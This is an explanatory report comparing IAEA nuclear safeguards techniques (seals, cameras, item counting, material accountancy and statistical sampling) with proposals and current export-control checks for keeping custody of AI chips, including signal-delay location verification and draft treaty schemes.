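# Nuclear safeguards seals, cameras and item counting applied to the custody of AI chips

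## What do seals and cameras do in nuclear safeguards, and how do AI chips differ from nuclear material?

Nuclear safeguards are the declarations, inspections and instruments that an outside body uses to check that a state keeps its nuclear material in peaceful use. The main such body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation. Its inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and stores, count and measure what they find, and install seals and cameras that keep working after the inspectors leave. The same techniques could in principle be used to track AI chips (also called accelerators), the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. A government or treaty body that wanted to know where a country's AI chips were, and whether anyone had moved them, would face much the same problem as a nuclear inspector, although chips are very different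 from nuclear material.

The IAEA's Statute came into force in 1957, and the agency carried out its first field inspection in 1962. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), most of its present authority comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, under which every party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states: 182 had comprehensive agreements; India, Israel and Pakistan had agreements covering specific items; and the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty had voluntary arrangements for selected facilities. Most of the world's AI chips are in China and the United States, which are both in the voluntary group.

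### The inspector's problem

Safeguards begin with a declaration. The operator (the company or state body that runs a facility) keeps an inventory of its nuclear material and records every change, and the state reports these figures to the IAEA. During a routine inspection, inspectors may check that the reports match the operator's records and verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material.

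If everything agrees, the inspectors have established that the store held, say, 84 containers on Tuesday, but not what it held afterwards. An operator who planned a diversion, the undeclared removal of an item from where it belongs, would wait until the inspectors had left.

Counting every day would solve this, but the IAEA has far too few inspectors. According to the IAEA, a core group of about 275 inspectors covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2023 the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on verification, an average of at most about eleven days per location. The effort is spread very unevenly, but a typical site still has no inspector present for most of the year.

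Everyday usage blurs the names of the techniques for covering those absences. The IAEA's equipment manual, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), treats accountancy as the basic measure. The operator declares an inventory and any changes to it, and inspectors check the figures independently. The simplest check is item counting, which establishes whether the declared number of individually identifiable items is present. Containment means the walls, containers and closures that make it hard to reach or remove an item without leaving evidence. Surveillance means observation, by cameras, sensors or people, that detects movement or tampering. A seal is a uniquely identifiable containment device that shows whether anyone has opened a closure. It does not prevent opening, since most seals can be cut in seconds.

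Seals and cameras help maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that an item verified earlier is still the same item, unaltered and in place. The IAEA manual describes containment and surveillance as complementary to accountancy and as a backup to it. These measures also save labour, because inspectors who trust the evidence collected between inspections can recount items less often.

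Iran illustrates how inspectors use seals after a long gap between inspections. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in June that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the IAEA's seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the US and Israeli attacks, and Iran had not told the agency how much survived or where it was. An intact seal would link the material inspectors find to their earlier count. Without one, they would have to re-verify the material by counting and identifying the items again.

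Seals and cameras monitor only material that a state has declared. They don't show whether the state also has undeclared material, which inspectors missed in Iraq before 1991. For 2024, the IAEA concluded for just 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most other states, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material.

### One container of spent fuel

The IAEA combines these techniques to monitor spent reactor fuel. Its *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes the process at a CANDU plant, a Canadian-designed heavy-water reactor whose operator replaces fuel bundles several times a day. Radiation detectors count the bundles as they leave the core for a cooling pond, where cameras record any activity. After about five years, the operator loads the bundles into a cask and moves them to a dry store, normally within a few kilometres. A neutron detector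 on the cask measures the radiation throughout the trip, as evidence that nobody has altered the contents. At the store, the operator transfers the fuel to a silo while a gamma-ray detector at the entrance monitors the loading and cameras record movements around the silo.

Once the operator has closed the storage container, inspectors can fix a seal across the closure, and nobody needs to see the fuel after that. On later visits, an inspector examines the container for damage, confirms that the seal is the one the agency issued, and looks for signs of tampering. With the most common type of metal seal, the inspector attaches a new seal and takes the old one back to Vienna for examination. The result is yes or no, which makes this an "attributes test" in the IAEA glossary's terms, like checking whether an item emits radiation within a specified range.

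If the seal passes inspection, the accountancy record of how many fuel bundles went into the container years earlier is still valid. The container and its seal limited the ways someone could change the number of bundles inside. Cameras and detectors monitored the fuel while it was being moved, before a seal on the final container could protect it.

None of these measures is much use alone. If nobody checked a container's contents at loading, an intact seal shows only that the container still holds whatever went in. Even an accurate count can be out of date by the next day if the container isn't sealed. A seal also protects only the closure, and a thief might cut through a wall instead, so inspectors examine the container as well as the seal. In 2024 they checked dry storage casks in Canada with a laser system that maps the surface of a container's closure weld and compares the map with an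 earlier one. The IAEA has added this system to its equipment for verifying containment.

Radiation from spent fuel makes opening a loaded container slow, expensive and hazardous, so everyone involved would much rather use seals and cameras to preserve the old count than repeat it.

### How many seals, how many cameras

The newest worldwide figures, for 2025, are nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) cites them from a video that the IAEA showed in Vienna in November.

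Older seal counts seem to contradict these figures and one another, mostly because they measure different things. The IAEA's 2014 page *Equipment Used in Safeguards* gives about 20,000 seals a year, and other publications give figures from 16,000 to nearly 28,000. Some figures cover the seals in place at one time, some cover the seals that inspectors verified over a year, and some cover only the single-use metal type.

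| Year | Seals | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 19,662 | Seals that inspectors detached and then verified | IAEA |
| 2009 | 8,532 | Seals that inspectors verified in place | IAEA |
| 2014 | about 20,000 | Metal seals in a year's use | IAEA |
| about 2016 | more than 23,000 | All seals in place at nuclear facilities | IAEA |
| about 2016 | about 16,000 | Metal seals that the agency distributes and verifies in a year | IAEA |
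| 2021 | about 27,900 | Seals that inspectors verified in the year | IAEA |
| 2023 | 26,000 | Seals that the agency verified in the year | IAEA |
| 2025 | more than 24,000 | Seals that the agency verified in the year | Xinhua |

The two figures for 2009 add up to 28,194, which is the total to compare with the last three rows. The seal count has fallen by less than 15% in sixteen years, while the number of cameras has risen from 1,133 to nearly 1,400. It is not obvious why. Devices that cover a whole area may account for some of the decline. The IAEA describes a laser curtain that detects intrusion into a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask. But only five facilities had one by the end of 2024, so it cannot explain much.

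### Chips, trays, racks and halls

An AI chip is a package that fits in a hand and contains one or more large pieces of silicon and, in most current designs, stacks of fast memory beside them. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games and turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The largest maker is the American company Nvidia.

AI chips run in groups, with several in each tray, a removable server unit that also holds ordinary processors and network connections. Trays slide into a cabinet called a rack, which also houses their power and cooling equipment. Rows of racks fill a data hall, and a data centre consists of one or more halls and the electrical and cooling plant that serves them. The densest racks need liquid cooling because air cannot remove the heat fast enough. Coolant flows through metal plates pressed against the chips,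 and hoses connect every tray to the rack's plumbing.

### Where chips are easier, and where they are harder

Custody of AI chips, meaning a checkable record of where each chip is and who has had access to it, would in some respects be easier than custody of nuclear material, mainly because chips are discrete items that can be counted. Much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas, and every measurement of it carries some error. At plants that handle material in bulk, the recorded and measured amounts never match exactly, so the IAEA tests whether the difference, which it calls material unaccounted for, is larger than measurement error would explain.

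The IAEA manual distinguishes three kinds of shortfall. In a gross defect, a whole item is missing. In a partial defect, a fraction of the declared amount is missing. In a bias defect, someone has skimmed off small amounts over a long period, and detecting this takes laboratory analysis with an error typically below 1%. Chips have no equivalent of a bias defect because they are counted in whole units, so any shortfall means that at least one chip is missing. Partial defects have a rough equivalent, since an operator could swap a chip for an older or broken one in similar housing. A count alone would miss the swap, so inspectors also have to check each chip's identity.

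Chips are also easier to identify individually than nuclear material in bulk form. Fuel assemblies carry serial numbers, but one gram of uranium powder is interchangeable with any other gram of the same composition. Chip makers can give every chip its own number, and many recent chips also contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity cryptographically, a process known as attestation. The inspectorate, meaning the outside body that verifies the operator's declarations, could be an international agency, a rival state, a national regulator or an accredited auditor. It could in principle collect these proofs from a whole data hall without opening a rack, though their reliability would depend on how well the keys had been kept secret.

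Despite these advantages, chips are harder to inspect in one important way because they emit no radiation. In the spent fuel example, radiation detectors counted the bundles as they left the reactor, travelled with the cask and monitored the loading of the silo. Most nuclear material of concern gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so an inspector with a handheld instrument can test what is inside a closed metal cylinder. Swabs from a building can even reveal minute traces of material that has since left it. A boxed chip gives off nothing to detect, and a warehouse that held ten thousand chips last month keeps no residue of them. A running chip draws power and sheds heat, but both stop when someone switches it off. Chip inspectors would therefore have to rely more heavily on seals, cameras and counts than nuclear inspectors, who can also measure radiation.

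Chips are also small and easy to sell. A technician could carry a chip and its circuit board out under one arm, while a loaded spent fuel cask weighs many tonnes and its contents would kill anyone who handled them without shielding. A single high-end chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and most buyers have ordinary uses for it, so a diverted chip, unlike plutonium, can disappear into a legitimate market. Chips also need far less preparation before use. Someone who steals spent fuel must still separate the plutonium and build a weapon, whereas someone who steals a tray of chips needs a compatible rack, electricity and cooling.

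Nuclear safeguards use a threshold for concern called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb (8 kg for plutonium). AI chips have no comparable threshold. One missing chip makes no difference to what a country can do with AI, while ten thousand might make a large difference. Physics doesn't determine where to draw the line between them, so that is a policy decision.

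AI chips also need custody for much less time than nuclear material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a store of it needs custody for longer than any institution has lasted. New generations of AI chips arrive every year or two, and after perhaps five years an operator may prefer to replace the old ones. A seal on a rack would only have to last that long, which is well within the working life of existing nuclear seals. But an inspectorate would also need to notice a diversion quickly, because a year's delay would take up a good part of the period in which the chips matter most.

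The last difference is probably the most troublesome in practice. An operator with billions of dollars in chips will want them running all the time, while seals suit things that nobody touches. Cameras are also easier to use in a quiet store. The IAEA can set longer intervals between pictures there because moving the material takes a crane, which is easy to spot. In a data hall, chips fail, technicians swap trays, and the coolant has to keep flowing throughout.

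A working plant is therefore the closer nuclear comparison for a data hall. The IAEA does safeguard working plants, but with much more equipment. According to the IAEA, a typical CANDU reactor has around 20 sensors, and the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, which recovers plutonium from spent fuel, has more than 20 purpose-built systems with hundreds of neutron and gamma detectors. These instruments would have nothing to measure in a rack of chips.

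### An example facility

An imaginary facility has 1,400 liquid-cooled racks, each with 18 trays of 4 chips. That makes 72 chips per rack, and 25,200 trays and 100,800 chips in total.

The layout matches that of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs in 18 liquid-cooled compute trays, four to a tray. Nvidia kept the same arrangement in the later GB300 NVL72 and Vera Rubin NVL72. The real rack also has nine trays of network switches, which contain no AI chips but which an inspector would still have to tell apart from the compute trays. Each GPU is a package containing two large pieces of silicon, and Nvidia for a time counted the pieces and called the Vera Rubin rack "NVL144" before going back to 72. A custody agreement would therefore need to specify whether it counts packages, as in the figure of 100,800, or pieces of silicon.

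The single site in this example would need many seals and cameras compared with the IAEA's worldwide totals. One seal on each rack would take 1,400 seals, about 6% of the number the agency verified in 2025. One seal on each tray would take 25,200, roughly as many as the agency verified that year. One camera for each rack would take about as many cameras as the IAEA maintains worldwide.

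## Who has proposed physical custody of AI chips, and what checks exist today?

No international body inspects AI chips, and no treaty requires states to declare them. The plans for physical custody have come from researchers, who mostly wanted a way to verify a future agreement on AI. Most of the checks that governments and companies carry out today serve US export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips out of China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

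### What the proposals would install

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) adapted nuclear verification methods to AI chips in an early and detailed proposal. Baker imagined a treaty under which each state would tell an international organisation the locations, specifications and unique identifiers of its cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them. Chips of data-centre quality would be legal only in factories, data centres, storage facilities and facilities that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. This would make enforcement much simpler, because any such chip found elsewhere would be a violation, however it got there.

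Baker then matched methods to the ways a state might cheat. To catch a factory under-reporting its output, inspectors could put instruments on the production machines, track purchases of materials, and check everything that passes through the controlled exits (portal monitoring). For chips in transit, Baker suggested cameras on the shipment and GPS devices on the vehicles. At a data centre, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the declared inventory, ask to see those chips and examine them for tampering. They would also count the chips in the server rooms, look for undeclared ones elsewhere in the building, and compare the building with its declared layout to find any hidden rooms. Video cameras would record between visits. An operator who couldn't produce a chip might claim to have shipped it out the day before, so Baker suggested requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period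 before sending them on.

Baker counted at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to keep many chips at undeclared locations. Baker listed three layers against tampering with chips at declared locations: inspections, cameras and human sources such as informants. The layers are not fully independent, since several rely on the same declared inventory. Baker presented the system as evidence that nuclear methods could be adapted, and said explicitly that it was not a policy suggestion.

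Baker's list for data centres does not include seals. Chips, unlike spent fuel, are safe to recount, so Baker's inspectors would keep sampling them. Whether that is less of a burden than sealing depends on how much each sample disrupts the operator's work.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how soon various checks could be ready. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In the low-tech version of their plan, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips don't leave. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could start this immediately if they granted access. The high-tech version, in which chips report their own location, would probably have to wait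 for more tamper-resistant chips. Most of the other methods in their survey needed years of research.

They preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together handle a training run that once required one large site. In the example facility, 5,000 chips would fill about 70 of the 1,400 racks. An inspectorate might therefore have to monitor many fairly small sites as well as the large, well-known ones.

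*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later draft treaty from the same institute, goes much further. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a concentration of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Newer chips are faster, so two trays from the example facility would exceed the limit.

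The coalition would first have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues listed supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites), whistleblowers and national intelligence as ways to do this. The coalition would then gather the chips at monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access. If engineers could build tamper-resistant controls into the chips, later inspections could be less frequent.

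In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to evaluate states. Krawec judged how technically difficult each counterpart would be, who would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. The counterpart of a nuclear plant's itemised inventory is a "hardware inventory report", in which an AI developer or data-centre operator would confidentially send a central authority a list of its chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rated the report's feasibility as low for now because no authority exists that could demand it. Krawec rated the feasibility of a public database of news, patents and shipping records as high because independent researchers could build one without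 permission.

### Where the proposals agree and differ

All these plans begin with a declared inventory, as nuclear safeguards do, and check it using several sources of evidence. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could begin counting at once, while Krawec rated even the inventory report as unlikely in the short term. They differ partly because Scher and Thiergart assumed governments strongly committed to an agreement, whereas Krawec treated the absence of such a commitment as the main obstacle. Inspectors could count chips without new technology, but they would need the authority to enter the buildings where the chips are kept.

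Krawec's requirement of an international body may be stricter than necessary, because a supplier state can demand an inventory as a condition of sale, as the United States already does for some foreign data centres. Such conditions do not help a rival state that wants to inspect American data centres, however, and a treaty between the United States and China would have to cover both countries' chips.

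The plans also differ on the purpose of physical checks. Baker expected mechanisms built into the chips to verify how people used them, and wanted inspections to confirm that those mechanisms were present and intact. Scher and his co-authors instead want physical access to make up for the lack of trustworthy mechanisms, so better chips would let inspectors withdraw to some extent under the draft treaty.

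### Smuggling and export checks

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the rules. The volume of smuggling shows how little anyone knows about where chips go after sale. In October 2026, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cited an estimate that smugglers had moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough to fill the example facility more than four times.

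The estimate is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a report on chip tracking from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in an interview that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes. These give a minimum, he said, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. The true total is twice the known one if half of all smuggling goes undetected, and ten times the known one if nine-tenths does.

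Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and each sale is a chance to divert them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Chip designers and server makers generally aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips.

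BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own disclosures. Its officials also visit foreign buyers to make end-use checks. US authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments that looked risky, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers cover the journey, when a chip is boxed and cannot be queried electronically.

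An end-use check resembles a nuclear inspection, but the inspector often has no proper declaration to verify. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS's records list what exporters have shipped to a buyer over the years, but not what should be in a particular building today. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs either. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. US prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers.

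The main exception on inventories is the validated data centre programme, which BIS created in October 2024 to let preapproved foreign sites obtain advanced chips more quickly. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), approval follows a review that may cover a site's customers, security and compliance procedures, and the host government must give assurances that the technology will be safe. Avellar and Grunewald say that approved sites must keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year.

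These logs are the nearest thing to nuclear accountancy in current AI chip controls. But they are the operator's own records, so a dishonest operator could leave a missing chip on the list. They provide no continuity of knowledge unless someone compares them with the racks. Six months is also about a tenth of a chip's useful life.

### The November 2026 rules

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could rent them in another country. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, a position it reaffirmed in 2014.

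A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows the gap. Since 19 November, it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre when the supplier knows that the site will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located" and depends on who their customers are, although some press accounts, including Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), described it as restricting data centres located in embargoed countries.

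Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, or just over four racks of the newer chips in the example facility. The rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites. Sites that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social networks are exempt.

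The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States or owned by an American parent company are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements.

Physical custody would help only a little with the part of the rule about remote customers. A chip can stay in its declared rack for years, with every seal intact, while its operator rents it to a company the rule covers. An inventory would show how much computing power the site had, but customer records would be needed to show who used it. The rule therefore relies heavily on data centres and exporters to investigate their customers and those customers' owners.

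### Locating a chip by signal delay

US legislators and researchers have recently focused mostly on a method that needs no visit. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a fresh random challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and returns it, which is a form of attestation. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

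No signal travels faster than light, so the delay in a chip's reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark that contacted it. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the signal's speed, the chip can be no further away than *vt*/2. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. The real distance is normally much shorter, because cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip itself add time. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each.

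Delay checks locate chips much less precisely than GPS, but GPS signals are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that delay checks are harder to falsify and still precise enough to be useful for export controls. They are also cheap, with Avellar and Grunewald citing estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chips' firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks.

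An operator can obscure a chip's location by sending its traffic on a detour, but this can only make the chip seem further from a landmark. Making it seem closer takes a faster connection than the inspectorate allowed for, such as a private fibre line. The inspectorate can guard against this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, but this enlarges the search area, and the 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. Someone who took over a landmark could falsify the measurements directly. Worst of all, as Scher and Thiergart warned, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine near the landmark answer in its place.

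The method also works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot track chips during shipping or in warehouses, where smugglers have many of their opportunities. A chip that never responds might be in a box, broken, switched off or in another country.

Engineers have built a simple version for the H100. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald reported that Nvidia was developing its own version, which would measure delays to servers that Nvidia runs. It would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation in the example racks. Nvidia's related fleet-management software is opt-in, so an operator with something to hide can decline to install it. Landmark servers run by a company might satisfy BIS, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept an American company's measurements as proof that American chips were where they should be.

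The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, advanced chips would need security mechanisms before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The bill doesn't specify a technique, so delay checks are one option among several. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version unanimously in March 2026, but Tavenner still described the bill as a proposal on 30 October. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

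### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald rated the methods they thought regulators could introduce within about a year. The ratings below are for methods of establishing where chips are. Avellar and Grunewald also considered random recalls of individual chips highly effective but novel.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
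| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote inspection by fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Live video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

Video scores lower than a visit mainly because an operator might stage the scene or replace the live feed with AI-generated video. In a walkthrough, staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald suggested placing each one in view of another, so that the second would record anyone who tampered with the first.

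Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET judged video inspections more harshly than Avellar and Grunewald did. The CSET team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and delay checks met all four conditions. Video inspections, GPS and inventory software failed on security. The disagreement is partly about standards, since Avellar and Grunewald gave a method credit for making smuggling more expensive even if a determined smuggler could defeat it.

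The CSET team also modelled costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. This favours delay checks as a routine screen, but the result depends on the task modelled, which was finding chips outside their intended locations. The team still wanted physical inspections as a follow-up. Avellar and Grunewald proposed a similar arrangement, with continuous delay checks, periodic video inspections, and visits reserved for risky exports or suspicious results.

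The "high" ratings deserve some caution. No regulator yet uses delay checks to enforce export controls, so their rating is a judgement about a design. On-site inspection has a longer record, but Avellar and Grunewald's own account of the alleged Super Micro scheme shows that the value of a visit depends on how well the inspector examines the equipment.

### Why an approximate location is not custody

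An export regulator mainly wants to know whether a chip has crossed a border, but the chip's location is not always enough. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chip exports to China to case-by-case review, so a chip that replies from China may be there lawfully. The regulator therefore needs a register of where each chip is supposed to be. Both IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining delay checks with such a register.

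Custody requires far more precision. Suppose the operator of the example facility moved ten racks to an undeclared building 30 km away. The extra distance would add about 0.3 milliseconds to each reply, which ordinary variation in network traffic could easily hide, and the 720 chips would still answer with the right keys from the right region. The delay records might look normal even though the move would seriously violate Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

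A delay check also does not show who has had access to a chip. A technician could open a tray, connect it to an undeclared network or attach equipment to the board without measurably changing the delay. The check provides no evidence of what happens between checks, whereas a seal opened between inspections is still broken when the inspector arrives.

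## How are chips counted and identified, and how many must be checked?

Seals and cameras can only preserve a count that somebody has already made. In the example facility, inspectors would first have to check that 100,800 chips were in the slots where the operator said they were. Handling every chip would take far too long, so they would check a sample large enough to reveal a serious loss. They would also need a way to tell the right chip from a substitute.

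### An inventory check, step by step

The operator first supplies an itemised list. Krawec describes the nuclear version, which gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of all the material at a facility, and any changes since the last report. A chip list would give each chip's model and serial number, its rack, tray and position, and whether it was running, in storage or awaiting repair. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator also send a rack map, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors.

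The inspectors compare the list with the books. The IAEA calculates material unaccounted for (MUF) as follows:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything that arrived, Y is everything that left, and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose the example facility began the year with 100,800 chips, received 450 and sent out 450. The book total is then 100,800, and if the operator can find only 100,795, five chips are unaccounted for. Where a site holds only countable items, the IAEA expects the difference to be zero. Any other figure calls for an investigation, although the cause may be a bookkeeping mistake.

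The next step is to freeze movements. The IAEA schedules its main yearly verification during or shortly after the operator's own stocktaking. In a data hall, the chips could keep computing during the freeze, but technicians would have to stop swapping trays and the loading dock would have to close. Baker also proposes stationing inspectors at room and building exits to examine anything that leaves during the check.

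No one should draw the sample before then, because an operator who knew the selected serial numbers in advance could make sure that those chips were present. A rival state that controlled the draw could also steer it towards the racks it most wanted to see. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) addresses the same problem for digital records. For chips, a simple solution would be for each side to commit to a secret number before either reveals its own. A public formula would then turn the two numbers into a list of serial numbers that neither side could have chosen alone.

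The inspectors go to each listed position, find the chip, check its identity and record the result. They also need a time limit, since a chip produced after six hours may have come from another building. After checking every position, they compare their results with the list. The operator might explain an empty slot with a repair ticket and a courier's receipt, which the inspectors would check against the repairer's records. If nobody can explain it, the inspectors can at least use the paper trail to find out whom to ask. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last recorded holder of a diverted chip responsible for it, which would give every company in the chain a reason to watch its customers.

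### How many missing chips would matter, and how soon?

A sample cannot rule out the loss of one chip unless it covers nearly every chip in the building, so the inspectorate has to decide how large a loss it must be able to detect. For nuclear material, the threshold is the significant quantity, roughly one bomb's worth: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

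The permissible delay in detecting a diversion depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components, so inspectors should come more often when this conversion time is shorter. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low enriched uranium. The IAEA has traditionally had two goals for a facility. The quantity goal is to establish that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the whole accounting period, even a little at a time. The timeliness goal is to check often enough during the year to rule out an abrupt diversion of that size.

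For chips, existing proposals and rules imply very different quantities. Eight chips from the example facility would exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and about 300 would reach the threshold in the American remote-access rule, although that rule doesn't address theft. Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, a much higher figure because it concerns only very large training runs. The calculations below mostly use 1,000 chips, about 1% of the example facility, or 14 racks.

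Baker's figure includes a period of use, which makes sense because a training run needs a certain amount of computation, which a few chips can do slowly or many can do quickly. A bomb, by contrast, needs a certain mass of plutonium all at once. A threshold of 1,000 chip-years would cover both 1,000 chips missing for a year and 6,000 missing for two months. The second case is realistic, since Baker notes that PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, took about 6,000 chips two months to train.

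The nearest equivalent to a conversion time for chips would be very short, because someone with a building, power and cooling ready could probably have stolen trays running within days. But a training run takes longer, and an inspectorate that discovered the loss halfway through could still intervene. Two months therefore seems a reasonable first guess at a timeliness goal, and the twice-yearly reports that the United States requires from approved foreign data centres would be too slow to meet it.

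### From a threshold to a sample

Let *N* be the number of chips on the list and *M* the number missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − *M*/*N*. If each pick is independent, the chance that *n* picks in a row all turn out to be present is (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ. The inspectors want this to be no more than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of detecting the loss. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

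*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

With 100,800 chips, 1,000 of them missing and *p* set at 90%, the result is about 231. For 100 missing chips it is about 2,320.

Independent picks could land on the same chip twice, which no inspector would allow. For a sample without repeats, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* gives the exact formula:

*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *M*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

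Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no missing chip. The table compares the two formulas for a 90% chance of detection in the example facility.

| Missing chips | Checks, simple formula | Checks, exact formula | Share of chips checked (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 | 23 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 231 | 231 | 0.2% |
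| 100 | 2,320 | 2,294 | 2% |
| 10 | 23,209 | 20,731 | 21% |
| 1 | 232,100 | 90,720 | 90% |

The simple formula is accurate as long as the sample is a small part of the inventory. It fails in the last row, where it calls for more than twice as many checks as there are chips, because it assumes that inspectors can draw the same chip more than once.

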